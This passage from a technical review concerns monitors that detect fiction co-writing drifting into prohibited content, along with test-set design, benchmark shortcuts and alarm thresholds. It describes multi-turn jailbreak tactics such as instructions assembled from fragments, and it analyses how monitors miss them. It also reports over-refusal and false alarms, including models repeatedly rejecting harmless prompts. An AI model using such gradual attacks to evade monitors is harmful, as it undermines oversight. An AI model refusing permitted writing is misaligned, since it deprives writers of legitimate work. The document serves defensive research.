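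| Writing model | Harmful, no monitor (%) | Refused, no monitor (%) | Harmful, classifier (%) | Refused, classifier (%) | Harmful, TrajSafe (%) | Refused, TrajSafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 8.9 | 29.5 | 55.5 | 9.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4 | 21.2 | 14.4 | 62.3 | 0.8 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.4 | 12.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 0.8 | 15.1 |

These results are much better than the classifier's on both types of error. In the test's 146 permitted conversations, TrajSafe added at most four unnecessary refusals for any model. It intervened on about 5% of turns in permitted conversations and 27% to 40% of turns in violating ones. It added about 3 seconds to a turn that took 9.6 seconds without a monitor.

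The test still differs from co-writing because its permitted conversations grew out of harmless requests that sound risky, not out of stories. Some of the training scenarios also came from the same collections as the test. On scenarios from an unrelated benchmark, TrajSafe reduced harmful conversations from 73% to 15% with Llama and from 38% to 8% with Qwen. It also intervened on 13% of the questions in a general knowledge test. In one kind of error, it mistook a written case history for a real consultation and told the model to recommend a specialist. It could make the same mistake with a scene in which a fictional doctor examines a patient.

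In one published example, a simulated parent alternated between asking how to spy on a son's phone secretly and asking about open parental controls. TrajSafe intervened on the two requests for secret surveillance and allowed the three legitimate ones. With the same behaviour in co-written fiction, a writer whose story strayed at turn 8 could continue normally at turn 9, whereas THRD's refusal is permanent.

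TrajSafe acts before the model writes, so it can't check whether the model followed its instruction. A service could use a monitor like TrajSafe to steer the reply and one like TurnGate to check the draft, but nobody has tested that combination.

### Responses within a story

A co-writing service has six main ways to respond. The table shows what each might look like at turn 10 of the Ines story, where the user asks for the page from her notebook.

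| Response | What the writer sees |
|---|---|
| Change direction | The nephew burns the page before anyone can read it |
| Summarise | Ines fills a page with colours and hours, and the chapter moves on to the next morning |
| Step outside the story | A question about what the page needs to do for the plot |
| Decline the passage | A note that the model won't write this page, with the rest of the story intact |
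| End the conversation | A notice that this story can't continue |
| Send for human review | A pause while a moderator reads the story |

TrajSafe's results are the closest evidence for **changing direction**. In violating conversations, it tended to divert and probe rather than flatly refuse, but the results pool all twelve actions, so they don't show how much diversion contributed. In the instructions for TRACE, Miah and colleagues require any alternative to stay in the same domain as the request, and they treat an unrelated change of subject as no better than compliance. By that standard, burning the notebook page would be acceptable, but having a circus arrive in the harbour would not. Miah and colleagues also warn against lecturing and against refusals that reveal what to leave out next time.

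**Summarising** has the best evidence from human participants, although that evidence isn't about stories. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants rated replies to requests that could be innocent or malicious. The replies either refused flatly, explained the refusal, offered a related topic, or gave general information without actionable detail, which the study calls partial compliance. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explanations and redirections fell in between.

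Summary is also an ordinary technique in fiction, so it may work even better there. But the study used single, prewritten replies, and the participants were playing assigned roles. They also rated full compliance highest even when their role was malicious, so the ratings measure only how users feel, not whether a reply is safe. Most of the nine models Zheng and colleagues examined rarely used partial compliance on their own, and several of the reward models developers use to train chat models scored it poorly. A service that wants the model to summarise will probably have to tell it to.

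**Stepping outside the story** lets the writer correct a misunderstanding, but the correction can also make the model less cautious. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 398 requests that sounded harmful but had an innocent purpose. The models' first replies met 10.5% to 37.6% of the user's actual need, and this rose to 37.0% to 75.2% after the simulated user explained the purpose in later messages. The share of conversations with a harmful reply also rose, from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 4.3% to 22.4% for GPT-5.4 and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of that increase comes from longer conversations containing more replies, since one harmful reply was enough for a conversation to be counted. Every simulated user was innocent, but a dishonest user could give the same explanations.

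How the service words the question may matter. In the same experiment, explaining a purpose increased the usefulness of replies about as much as repeating the request with the purpose attached, but added less than half as much harm. In fiction, asking what a passage has to accomplish is more useful than asking why the writer wants it, because the answer to the second question is nearly always that it is for the story. If the writer answers that the nephew must realise Ines is serious, the model can write that scene without a working procedure.

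Users may also need a way to step outside the story. In *RoleFUZZER*, the menacing game character must never admit that it is in a game, but it must de-escalate immediately if the player gives a real safety signal, such as an agreed safeword. For someone like the user writing as the lighthouse keeper, a brief, kind question outside the story seems the most suitable of the six responses, though none of these experiments measured whether asking one helps.

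**Declining one passage** is close to what AI Dungeon does. In this text adventure from Latitude, a model continues whatever the player writes. According to Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon*, the service generates several replies to each input so it can deliver another if one fails the filter. If the model can't produce an acceptable reply, the player sees a message with ways to continue. For private stories, the filter targets only content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude says players now rarely have trouble with the filter, but the company is describing its own product, and a filter with one narrow target should interrupt few stories.

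Generating several drafts also gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. If all four drafts break the rules and the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. Telling the model what to change before it tries again would be safer.

When a service declines a passage, it must also either keep or erase the part already written. The difference matters to at least one user. In a forum post titled *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a role-play writer complained that the service had begun to erase whole replies, where previously it had stopped at the violation and left the earlier text visible. Keeping the text saves the writer's work, but it also shows a hostile user exactly where the limit is.

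**Ending the conversation** has little evidence in its favour. TurnGate blocks only in this way, but Shen and colleagues chose it to keep the experiment simple. A persistent user can paste the old story into a new conversation, while an honest writer may lose weeks of work. Ending the conversation makes most sense after a user has repeatedly tried to obtain the most serious content, because the user's conduct is then a reason to act as well as the text.

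Human review of private fiction has a discouraging history. In 2021, Latitude added an automated filter to AI Dungeon and had staff review flagged stories. TechSpot (2021) reported that the filter censored a player who had typed "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", and that moderators had banned users for deliberately creating erotic content involving children. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* described players' anger over the loss of privacy.

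Latitude later gave up the practice. It states in *OpenAI and Filters* that no human moderates unpublished content and that it hopes to regain the trust of players hurt by its mistakes. The episode suggests that routine review of private fiction can make users lose trust in a service even when the reason for the review is serious, though players were objecting to the filter at the same time. It doesn't show that reviewers judged the stories badly. Review at the writer's request avoids most of that loss of trust, and AI Dungeon still offers it to people who think its software has given their published scenario the wrong age rating.

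### Reminders

The service can change the story's direction without showing the intervention in the text, by restating the original instructions to the model and letting it correct itself. *Drift No More?* tested this with language models playing customers of a shop and an airline. It measured how far each model's word probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, the reference for staying on task. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average difference by 6% to 12% across three models. Another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the task rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

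The study describes drift as a balance between forces that push a model off course and forces that pull it back. If $D_t$ is the difference from the reference at turn $t$, the researchers fit the line

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t.$$

When $b$ is negative, a large difference tends to shrink, and $D_t$ settles around $-a/b$. In a separate task, models had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user asked for a more casual one. With reminders, the estimated settling point fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70-billion-parameter version. These estimates are rough because the task had only eight turns. In the customer tests, drift sometimes resumed after the reminders.

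None of these tasks involved fiction or harmful content. A shop customer has one fixed goal, but a story is supposed to change, so reminding the model of the opening request could undo plot developments. Reminding it of the content rules would be more suitable because they stay the same throughout.

Latitude's *AI Dungeon Guidebook* warns that models often respond poorly to instructions not to mention something, and recommends telling them what to do instead. It adds that text near the end of the model's input can have an outsized influence. For the Ines story, a note just before turn 10 might therefore ask the model to keep the scene on the nephew's fear, without mentioning doses. This advice comes from a company's experience with its own game rather than a controlled test, but it takes very little effort to try.

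### Acting early or waiting

A monitor that acts early has several chances to prevent a violation, instead of the single chance it gets by waiting for the closure turn. TurnGate missed 18% of violations even though its training focused on that turn, and once the turn has passed, the violation can't be prevented. Early action can also be gentler, since a small change to the scene might be enough at turn 6, but by turn 10 the service may have to refuse the page that the writer has spent an hour building up to. Earlier dark passages also influence later ones, and in the experiment by Salmani and Lewis much of the decline came early, so a correction at turn 20 might have a lot to undo. If the writer is in distress, a monitor that waits might never act, because there may be no closure turn.

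One argument for waiting is that most dark stories never break the rules. The thriller about the engineer and its benign twin are word for word the same until turn 6, so no monitor can tell them apart before then. Refusing at turn 3 therefore punishes writers for something the rules allow, based on a guess about what they will ask for next. Before the closure turn, the user by definition can't carry out the harm, so waiting adds no risk if the check at that turn works.

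Early refusals may not make a conversation safer. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng and colleagues found that conversations that began with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful as those that began with a helpful answer. But the simulated users always carried on, whereas some real users would give up, and those might well include more frustrated novelists than determined attackers.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different responses. Let $p$ be the probability that the story will reach a violation, $m$ the probability that the check at the closure turn would miss it, and $e$ the probability that acting now would prevent it. If a missed violation costs $c_{\text{miss}}$ and acting now costs a permitted story $c$, then early action is worthwhile when

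$$p \, e \, m \, c_{\text{miss}} > (1 - p)\, c.$$

Suppose a missed violation does 20 units of harm and the closure check misses one violation in five. An early refusal that always works but does 1 unit of harm to a permitted story is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 20%. A small change of direction that works half the time and does 0.02 units of harm to a permitted story is worthwhile if $p$ is above about 1%. If a miss does 2,000 units of harm, as it might for sexual content involving minors, even the refusal is worthwhile if $p$ is above about 0.25%.

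With numbers like these, a service would steer the plot gently on weak evidence and wait until the closure turn to refuse, except for the most serious content. The least certain number is $e$ for a change of direction. TrajSafe's results suggest steering can work on simulated users, but a real writer who wants the notebook page can ask for it again.

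## Building test conversations

A monitor can get a perfect score on a test set by responding to something unrelated to harm, such as the length of the conversation. The drift signal that Mishra and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 1.0 on a public collection based on CoSafe, but so did a count of user turns. All 750 conversations labelled as violating have three user turns, and the other 1,050 have one.

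GPT-4o-mini, which read the text, did far worse, with an AUROC of 0.66, probably because many of the one-turn conversations are blunt requests for harmful material. The labels separate gradual attacks from direct ones, so a judge that correctly recognises harm in both groups scores lower. Comparing only conversations of equal length would normally expose a detector's reliance on length, but in this collection all conversations of the same length have the same label. This flaw also makes an alarm threshold set on the collection unreliable in use. When Mishra and colleagues applied that threshold to 120 ordinary chats, their weighted sum of signals flagged every one.

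The original dataset, *CoSafe*, didn't have this flaw. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote its 1,400 three-turn attacks to measure how often models give harmful replies, so they needed no permitted conversations. The flaw appears when someone reuses a set of attacks to test a monitor, because the permitted conversations then have to come from another source.

### Equal lengths, benign twins and new wording

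Mishra and colleagues removed this shortcut from CRA-Bench, their template-based benchmark, by giving every conversation eight user turns. The same generator produces the violating conversations and their benign counterparts on the same topics, so a detector shouldn't be able to infer the label from the opening message's topic either.

Each violating conversation also has a label for its onset turn. If the onset is turn 4, when the first fragment of a dangerous procedure appears, a monitor that raises the alarm at turn 6 has a time to detection of two turns. A monitor that raises it at turn 2 does so before there is any violation to detect, but without the onset label it would look faster.

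Making good twins takes more than matching lengths. In the conversations that piece together private facts, only the permitted versions are about historical figures. The drift signal was higher for the permitted conversation in every pair, giving an AUROC of 0.000. This is as suspicious as a perfect score, because reversing the signal would give perfect detection. The twins must differ from the violating conversations in some systematic way besides harm.

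Repeated wording gives detectors another shortcut. The first version of CRA-Bench was built from 75 templates, and one user message appeared 200 times. For the second version, GPT-4o-mini wrote eight paraphrases of each template, which cut the most common message to 36 appearances. When Mishra and colleagues retrained and retested their detectors, CRA-Net's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829. On instructions assembled piece by piece, it fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

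They conclude that CRA-Net had partly memorised the templates. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a version of the network without protection against length shortcuts improved from 0.881 to 0.931 on the paraphrased set. With only 240 test conversations, chance may account for part of both changes.

The paraphrased test may still be too easy. Mishra and colleagues assigned whole conversations to training or testing, but both groups draw on the same 675 sentence patterns. A stricter test would keep every paraphrase of a template on one side of the split.

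*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a set of paired safe and unsafe dialogues about images, excludes any dialogue with a turn that is unsafe by itself, so a monitor has to use the history. For fiction, it would be better to keep all the stories and report results separately for those in which no turn looks harmful alone. Applying the exclusion to both halves of a test set would remove the frightening scenes from the permitted stories, and applying it only to the violating half would make a frightening scene a sign that the story is permitted.

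### MTID and its hard negatives

Shen and colleagues trained and tested TurnGate on the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID), a set of simulated conversations. They started with 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests and used a program to turn each one into 20 conversations, which gave them 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations.

The harmless conversations are *hard negatives*, permitted examples chosen because they resemble violations. In one published example, a user asks about the sociology of drug trafficking over three turns. Shen and colleagues found that three of the monitors they tested blocked this conversation, each at a different turn, while TurnGate let it finish. A test set of recipes and travel plans wouldn't have revealed those false alarms.

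One language model labeled the closure turn, and a second, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked that turn and the one before it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the exact closure point may depend on the choice of judge and on what the attacker already knows.

Every harmful conversation in MTID ends at its closure turn, while the harmless ones run until a model marks the question as fully answered. If the two stopping rules produce different typical lengths, a detector could use the turn number to help tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. In real co-writing, the story often continues after a violation, so a fiction test should include turns after closure.

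MTID is also smaller than it looks. Shen and colleagues keep all 20 conversations from one request on the same side of the split, which prevents leakage, and they reserve 15% of the requests for testing. TurnGate's false positive rate of 16.6% therefore rests on 60 harmless requests. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent conversations, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

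If all 1,200 test conversations were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. If the 20 versions of each request always got the same verdict, the effective sample size would be 60 and the margin about 9 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. A fiction test with 20 versions of one poisoning plot would have the same problem of correlated verdicts.

### Attacks from outside the training data

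To test CRA-Net on conversations unlike those in CRA-Bench, Mishra and colleagues combined the 750 CoSafe attacks with 222 ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. All 972 conversations have three user turns.

Llama Guard 3's AUROC fell from 0.996 on the synthetic conversations to 0.695 on the second test. CRA-Net, trained only on synthetic conversations, scored 0.919 on the second test. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from the developers of the Qwen models, scored 0.992 on the synthetic set and 0.997 on the second test. The second test was worth running because Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard had looked about equally good on the synthetic one.

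It is less clear what the test measured. Mishra and colleagues describe the attacks as human-written, but GPT-4 wrote most of the text. Yu and colleagues took single harmful prompts from an existing collection and had GPT-4 expand each into a conversation, intervening only when its safeguards interfered. The last message asks the original question, with the subject replaced by a phrase such as "a person with this condition". The user's aim doesn't escalate gradually the way it would in a story that drifts. The label also records the user's attempt, regardless of how the model replied. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a moderation model rated between 11% and 54% of the replies as harmful, depending on which model wrote them.

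A bigger problem is that every attack comes from one collection and every permitted conversation from another. The two could differ in message length, range of subjects, number of names or the model that wrote the replies. A monitor might respond to any of these differences, even if it had never seen either collection.

The results include strong evidence that something like this happened. Mishra and colleagues' weighted sum of signals had an AUROC of 0.063 on this test. If low scores had counted as suspicious instead of high ones, the AUROC would have been 0.937, higher than CRA-Net's. This implausible rule works here because the ShareGPT chats happen to score higher on these signals than the CoSafe attacks.

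Qwen3Guard's score may even be too good. Yu and colleagues checked 50 of their attacks and found that in three, the final question had changed its meaning or lost some of its force. If 6% of the attacks had become harmless, a monitor that judged content perfectly would rank those at random against the permitted chats, and its expected AUROC would be

$$0.94 \times 1 + 0.06 \times 0.5 = 0.97.$$

A score of 0.997 would then have to come partly from differences between the collections. This evidence is only suggestive, because three in fifty is a small count and an altered question may still be harmful.

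The permitted chats were also easy to classify, because Mishra and colleagues had removed any that contained unsafe keywords, a filter that would exclude most crime fiction. On MTID, whose harmful and harmless conversations come from the same program and share vocabulary, a larger version of Qwen3Guard missed 79% of the harmful ones and blocked 14% of the harmless ones. The two tests differ in other ways, including how subtle the attacks are, but the near-perfect result clearly doesn't carry over to MTID.

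In their transfer results, Mishra and colleagues report a false positive rate of 100% at 90% recall for Qwen3Guard, which can't be right given its AUROC of 0.997. At 90% recall, 10% of the attacks score below the threshold. If a share $f$ of the permitted conversations scores above it, the AUROC can be at most $1 - 0.1f$. An AUROC of 0.997 therefore allows a false positive rate of at most 3%.

Test sets with this design are common. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses 8,000 multi-turn conversations, half of them unsafe, assembled from XGuard-Train and WildChat. If each collection supplies one label, a classifier can again succeed by recognising the source. A developer can check for this by running the classifier on permitted conversations from both collections. If the scores differ clearly between collections, part of the measured performance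 comes from recognising the source.

### Kinds of attack left out of training

Mishra and colleagues also trained CRA-Net on four of CRA-Bench's five kinds of violation and tested it on the fifth. The table gives the AUROC for the ordinary network and for a variant trained to ignore the kind of violation.

| Kind left out of training | CRA-Net | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions assembled from fragments | 0.339 | 0.259 |
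| Behavioural conditioning | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Private facts pieced together | 0.418 | 0.511 |
| Harmful request to an established persona | 0.745 | 0.705 |
| Harmful request among long harmless turns | 0.636 | 0.762 |
| Mean | 0.628 | 0.647 |

The mean of about 0.65 overstates performance because it includes a perfect score on behavioural conditioning, which is easy to recognise from fading refusals, whatever else the network has learned. Without behavioural conditioning, the means are 0.53 and 0.56, close to guessing.

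The row for assembled instructions is the most worrying for fiction because the Ines story works that way. A network trained without such conversations usually ranked the harmless twin as more dangerous. The persona row is the closest to role-play and looks better. A third training method scored 0.984 on it but only 0.461 on the harmful request among harmless turns, so the remaining weakness depends on the training method.

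Increasing the number of kinds in training from two to four raised CRA-Net's mean on the three original kinds from 0.38 to 0.59. A fiction monitor would probably also benefit from many kinds of violation in its training data, but its developer should still leave out one kind at a time to test how the monitor handles a kind it wasn't trained on.

### Labels from language models

Human annotation is slow, so developers often use a language model to label their conversations. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) compared model labels with a person's. The researchers collected 43,851 conversation snippets from screenshots that Replika users had posted on Reddit. Six models screened these for unsafe content, and the final set contains 2,123 conversations that at least four models flagged. A human annotator and 20 models, including the original six, then labeled each conversation with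 one of eight categories of harm or "no harm".

The models' most common answer agreed with the annotator's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Nearly half the conversations were sexual and about a fifth harmless, so chance agreement would be roughly 30%. A kappa of 0.59 then means that the person and the models chose the same category about 71% of the time.

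The annotator then revised the labels while looking at the models' answers. This probably corrected some mistakes, but it also pulled the labels toward those answers, so the accuracy of up to 86% that Ren and colleagues report for individual models may be inflated. A second person who hadn't seen the models' answers would have been a better check.

The models' false positive rates varied widely. Of 465 conversations with a final label of no harm, Mistral Medium 3 flagged 90%, GPT-5.4 26%, Claude Opus 4.6 23% and a small Qwen model with reasoning on only 3%. A developer who switched judges could find most of the permitted half of a test set labeled as violations. In one misjudged conversation, the user and Replika role-play an escape from a group planning a sacrifice, and some of the models classified the conversation as physical aggression.

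These rates would be lower on typical conversations, because every harmless example in the set had already been wrongly flagged by most of the screening models. Harmful conversations that fewer than four of the six models flagged never reached the annotator, so the set also can't be used to identify what such models tend to miss together.

The published false positive rates also seem inconsistent with the screening. If at least four of six models flagged every conversation, the six models' false positive rates on the harmless ones should average at least 67%, but the published rates average 45%. Perhaps the models answered differently on a second run, or the two stages counted flags differently. A developer who relies on a judge should run it more than once to see how many labels change.

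The judge's instructions also affect its labels. Juneja and Lomidze had GPT-5 label each reply from a companion app in relation to the message just before it. This method suits a test of how an app responds to distress, but a judge using it would label Ines's notebook page as harmless.

Human annotators don't agree perfectly either. When three of them labelled replies to CoSafe attacks as harmful or harmless, their Fleiss' kappa, a comparable measure of agreement, was between 0.66 and 0.69. *SimBench* (2025) describes DICES, a dataset that treats such disagreement as information. It contains judgments by 173 people from the United States and India on the last reply in 990 conversations, with about 72 responses to each question. A fiction test set could also keep individual votes, because a false alarm on a war scene that four in ten readers consider a violation is a smaller mistake than one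 on a scene that everybody accepts.

### Existing collections of stories and role-play

There appears to be no public collection of long co-written stories with matched permitted twins. Several datasets have part of what one would need:

- *RMTBench* (2025) has 80 characters and more than 8,000 rounds of role-play, but it measures how well models play their roles.
- The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes conversations that people wrote, with a human label for every turn. Its multi-turn conversations average three turns, and all of them contain a harmful turn, so none could serve as a permitted twin.
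- *HRGuard* (2026) has 500 dialogues with attackers and 500 with victims, all concerning manipulation in relationships. The victims' dialogues are a kind of permitted counterpart, but they aren't stories.

Test conversations are generally too short. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) compares five multi-turn safety sets that combine text and images. Average conversation length ranges from 3 to 7.3 turns across the sets, and no conversation has more than ten. The paper recommends publishing the full distribution of lengths, because an average can hide a large number of very short dialogues.

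Human-written stories are easier to find. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) uses two public sets, one of about 230 stories from writing workshops and one of about 300 from a Reddit forum. These could supply plots and openings, but they don't include a user's requests for the next scene. The fiction that Gupta and colleagues found in WildChat contains real requests and revisions, which makes it the best available source of ordinary co-writing. However, it has no twins and no onset or closure labels.

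### A specification for fiction

A useful test set could have 300 pairs of stories. That allows five pairs for each combination of five genres (crime, horror, war, romance and fantasy), three lengths (10, 30 and 60 turns) and the four cases in the table.

| Case | First story | Its twin |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited in itself | A character recites a working recipe | The lesson takes place, but the reader never learns the recipe |
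| Prohibited because of an earlier fact | A late scene humiliates a character whom the user based on a real colleague | The same scene, with an invented character |
| Assembled instructions | The last piece completes a procedure | The last piece is missing or unreadable |
| Distress through a character | The character's losses match what the user has said about their own life | An equally sad story with no such match |

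The first three cases give 225 violating stories. The stories in the fourth are permitted, and annotators should label the distress separately.

The same person and the same writing model should produce both stories in a pair. They write the first story, then return to the turn before the drift begins and continue in another direction. The stories then share an opening, a cast and a style, so a monitor can't succeed by recognising the source. Both should have the same number of turns and similar amounts of text. In some of the pairs that test for instructions assembled over several turns, only the model's replies should differ, because a monitor that reads only the user's messages can't tell those stories apart.

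The average story would have about 33 turns. If the onset falls halfway through on average, each pair requires writing about 50 turns, or 15,000 in all. At two minutes a turn, that is 500 hours of work, which is a lot for one researcher but modest for a company that runs a fiction service.

**Keeping the permitted stories dark.** The permitted stories need scenes that provoke false alarms, and a villain alone isn't enough. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flagged fewer than 0.7% of the lines spoken by immoral characters. Refusals by current models can suggest better scenes. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5 repeatedly rejected four harmless prompts as cyber misuse. The writers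 should draw on several models' mistakes, since a set built from one monitor's false alarms would be unfairly hard on that monitor.

Writers can't script unplanned drift, so the test conversations should include two groups of stories. For the first, writers should receive a target and try to steer the story toward it. For the second, they should receive only a genre and an opening, and be asked to make the story as gripping as possible. Annotators then find the stories in the second group that reached prohibited content anyway, and the writers produce a twin for each. Accidental violations may be rare, so the second group could need many more sessions than the first. Results for the two groups should stay separate, because a monitor that has learned to recognise users who push for prohibited content may miss a story that the model itself made worse.

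Sexual content involving minors can't appear in a test set, so a conversation that tests this rule should end with the user's request, and the monitor has to decide from the request and the ages given earlier. Replacing the correct figures in dangerous instructions with wrong ones would make a story safe to publish, but it would also change the right label, since the text would no longer complete a working procedure. Shen and colleagues recommend controlled access where appropriate, which would let approved researchers test on the full text while the public version omits the dangerous passages.

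**Labelling onset and closure.** CRA-Bench has onset labels and MTID has closure labels, but a fiction set needs both. At least three people should label each story, in two passes. On the first, they read one turn at a time and mark where they first become suspicious. On the second, knowing the ending, they mark the onset turn, the closure turn if there is one, and every passage that breaks the rules. The gap between first suspicion and onset shows how early a careful reader could have noticed a problem, which is a fairer standard for a monitor than labels made with hindsight.

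Kappa is a suitable measure of how well annotators agree on whether a story is violating or permitted. For onset and closure, it would count a one-turn difference the same as a thirty-turn difference, so the builders should instead report how many turns apart the annotators were. If annotators usually disagree about the onset by three turns, a two-turn lead in detecting it is weak evidence that one monitor is better than another. Low agreement on one kind of story probably means that the written rule is unclear, and the builders should rewrite it before collecting more labels.

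**Checking for shortcuts.** Before anyone tests a monitor, the builders should try to predict the labels from turn counts, words per turn, the number of names and the identity of the writer. Each AUROC should be close to 0.5. For $m$ violating and $n$ permitted stories, the standard error of an uninformative score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}.$$

With 225 of each, that is about 0.027, so a result between 0.45 and 0.55 would be unremarkable, but 0.65 would mean the stories need more work.

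All versions of a plot, including both stories in a pair, should go in the same set, either training or test. Further tests should leave a whole genre, or one of the four cases, out of the training data. For example, a monitor trained only on crime, war, romance and fantasy could be tested on permitted horror stories. Its false alarms on them would show how it might handle new genres that users invent.

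## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

A good test set shows a monitor's recall and false positive rate at every alarm threshold. The test set alone doesn't show how often a writer will get a false alarm or how many alarms will be correct, because those numbers also depend on story length and how rare violations are on the service.

### False alarms over a long story

Suppose a monitor checks every turn and wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted ones. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a permitted story of 60 turns would be

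$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{60} \approx 0.26.$$

To bring that down to 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one turn in 6,000.

Errors within a story usually aren't independent, because a monitor that wrongly flags one turn of a torture scene will probably wrongly flag the next one too. This clustering leaves the average at 0.3 wrongly flagged turns per story but reduces the number of stories that set off an alarm. If wrong flags came in runs of three, about 10% of permitted stories would set off an alarm. If the monitor flagged either every turn of a story or none, only 0.5% would. The figure for independent errors is close to the worst case of 30%, in which no story has more than one wrong flag.

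False alarms also cluster by genre, which is worse for writers in the affected genres. Suppose one story in ten is horror, and the monitor wrongly flags 4.1% of turns in horror and 0.1% elsewhere. The average is still 0.5%. Over 60 turns, the monitor would flag 14% of all permitted stories, compared with 26% if every turn had the same 0.5% error rate, but it would flag 92% of the horror stories and 6% of the rest. A developer should therefore count false alarms per story, separately for each genre and length, rather than extrapolate from a per-turn rate.

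### When violations are rare

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends heavily on how common violations are. Corll reports a recall of 90.8% and a false positive rate of 1.2% for peak plus accumulation. If one conversation in 1,000 violates the rules, a monitor with these rates would flag about 91 of the 100 violations in 100,000 conversations, along with about 1,199 of the 99,900 permitted conversations. Only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

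In general, if a share $\pi$ of conversations violates the rules, a monitor with recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$ has a precision of

$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}.$$

| Share of conversations that violate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 5.5% (Corll's test set) | 81.5% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |

If violations occur at a rate of one in 1,000, perfect recall would raise precision only from 7.0% to 7.7%. To make half the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.09%.

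The same effect shows up in research on online grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that raised an alarm in every grooming chat. They counted an alarm as correct only if it came at a risky message. By that measure, precision was 18.8% with ten ordinary chats for each grooming chat, and 4.7% with the full set of 11,733 ordinary chats and 69 grooming chats. Crediting any alarm in a grooming chat raised the second figure to 21.5%. Even that may be too high, because the ordinary chats were excerpts averaging 36 messages, while the grooming chats averaged about 2,000. Longer ordinary chats would have given the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

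A precision of 7% would be far too low for a monitor that ends stories, but it might be acceptable for one that makes a small change of direction in the plot or chooses which conversations a slower, more accurate monitor should check.

The slower monitor helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose both have the rates above, and the service acts only when both raise an alarm. If their errors were independent, precision would rise from 7% to 85%, while recall would fall to 82%. But if the second monitor also flagged half the permitted stories that the first had wrongly flagged, perhaps because both mistake a villain's speech for the user's opinion, precision would reach only 12%.

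### Measuring delay

*Time to detection* is the number of turns between the onset turn, where the movement toward prohibited content begins, and the alarm. Measures that penalise lateness come largely from research on spotting depression in people's social media posts. Losada and Crestani (2016), in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language use*, proposed one that became known as ERDE, for *early risk detection error*. It assigns a cost to each person:

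$$\mathrm{ERDE}_o = \begin{cases} c_{\text{fp}} & \text{false alarm} \\ c_{\text{fn}} & \text{missed case} \\ c_{\text{tp}}\left(1 - \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{\,k - o}}\right) & \text{correct alarm after } k \text{ posts} \\ 0 & \text{correctly no alarm} \end{cases}$$

The number $o$ works as a deadline. If $o = 50$ and both $c_{\text{tp}}$ and $c_{\text{fn}}$ are 1, the penalty for a correct alarm is 0.007 after 45 posts, 0.5 after 50 and 0.993 after 55. This sharp cutoff can hide large differences between late alarms. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) describes one depressed user whom a simple rule would identify after 66 posts and a more demanding rule after 92. With a deadline of 50, ERDE would score both alarms as no better than a miss.

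Sadeque, Xu and Bethard (2018), in *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media*, identified several problems with ERDE and proposed *latency-weighted F1* instead. Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, applied it to grooming. An alarm after $l$ messages receives the penalty

$$\mathrm{penalty}(l) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-p(l - 1)}} - 1,$$

which rises smoothly from 0 toward 1. The detector's speed is 1 minus the median penalty over the grooming chats it catches, and its final score is F1 times speed. The best detector that Vogt and colleagues built had an F1 of 0.89 and a speed of 0.91, for a score of 0.81.

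The constant $p$ determines what counts as late. By convention, the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median chat length, which here was 1,055 messages. Vogt and colleagues thought that was far too late and set the 0.5 point at 90 messages, the median point by which about 20 grooming messages had appeared. That point varied so much between chats that they recommend setting $p$ separately for each one.

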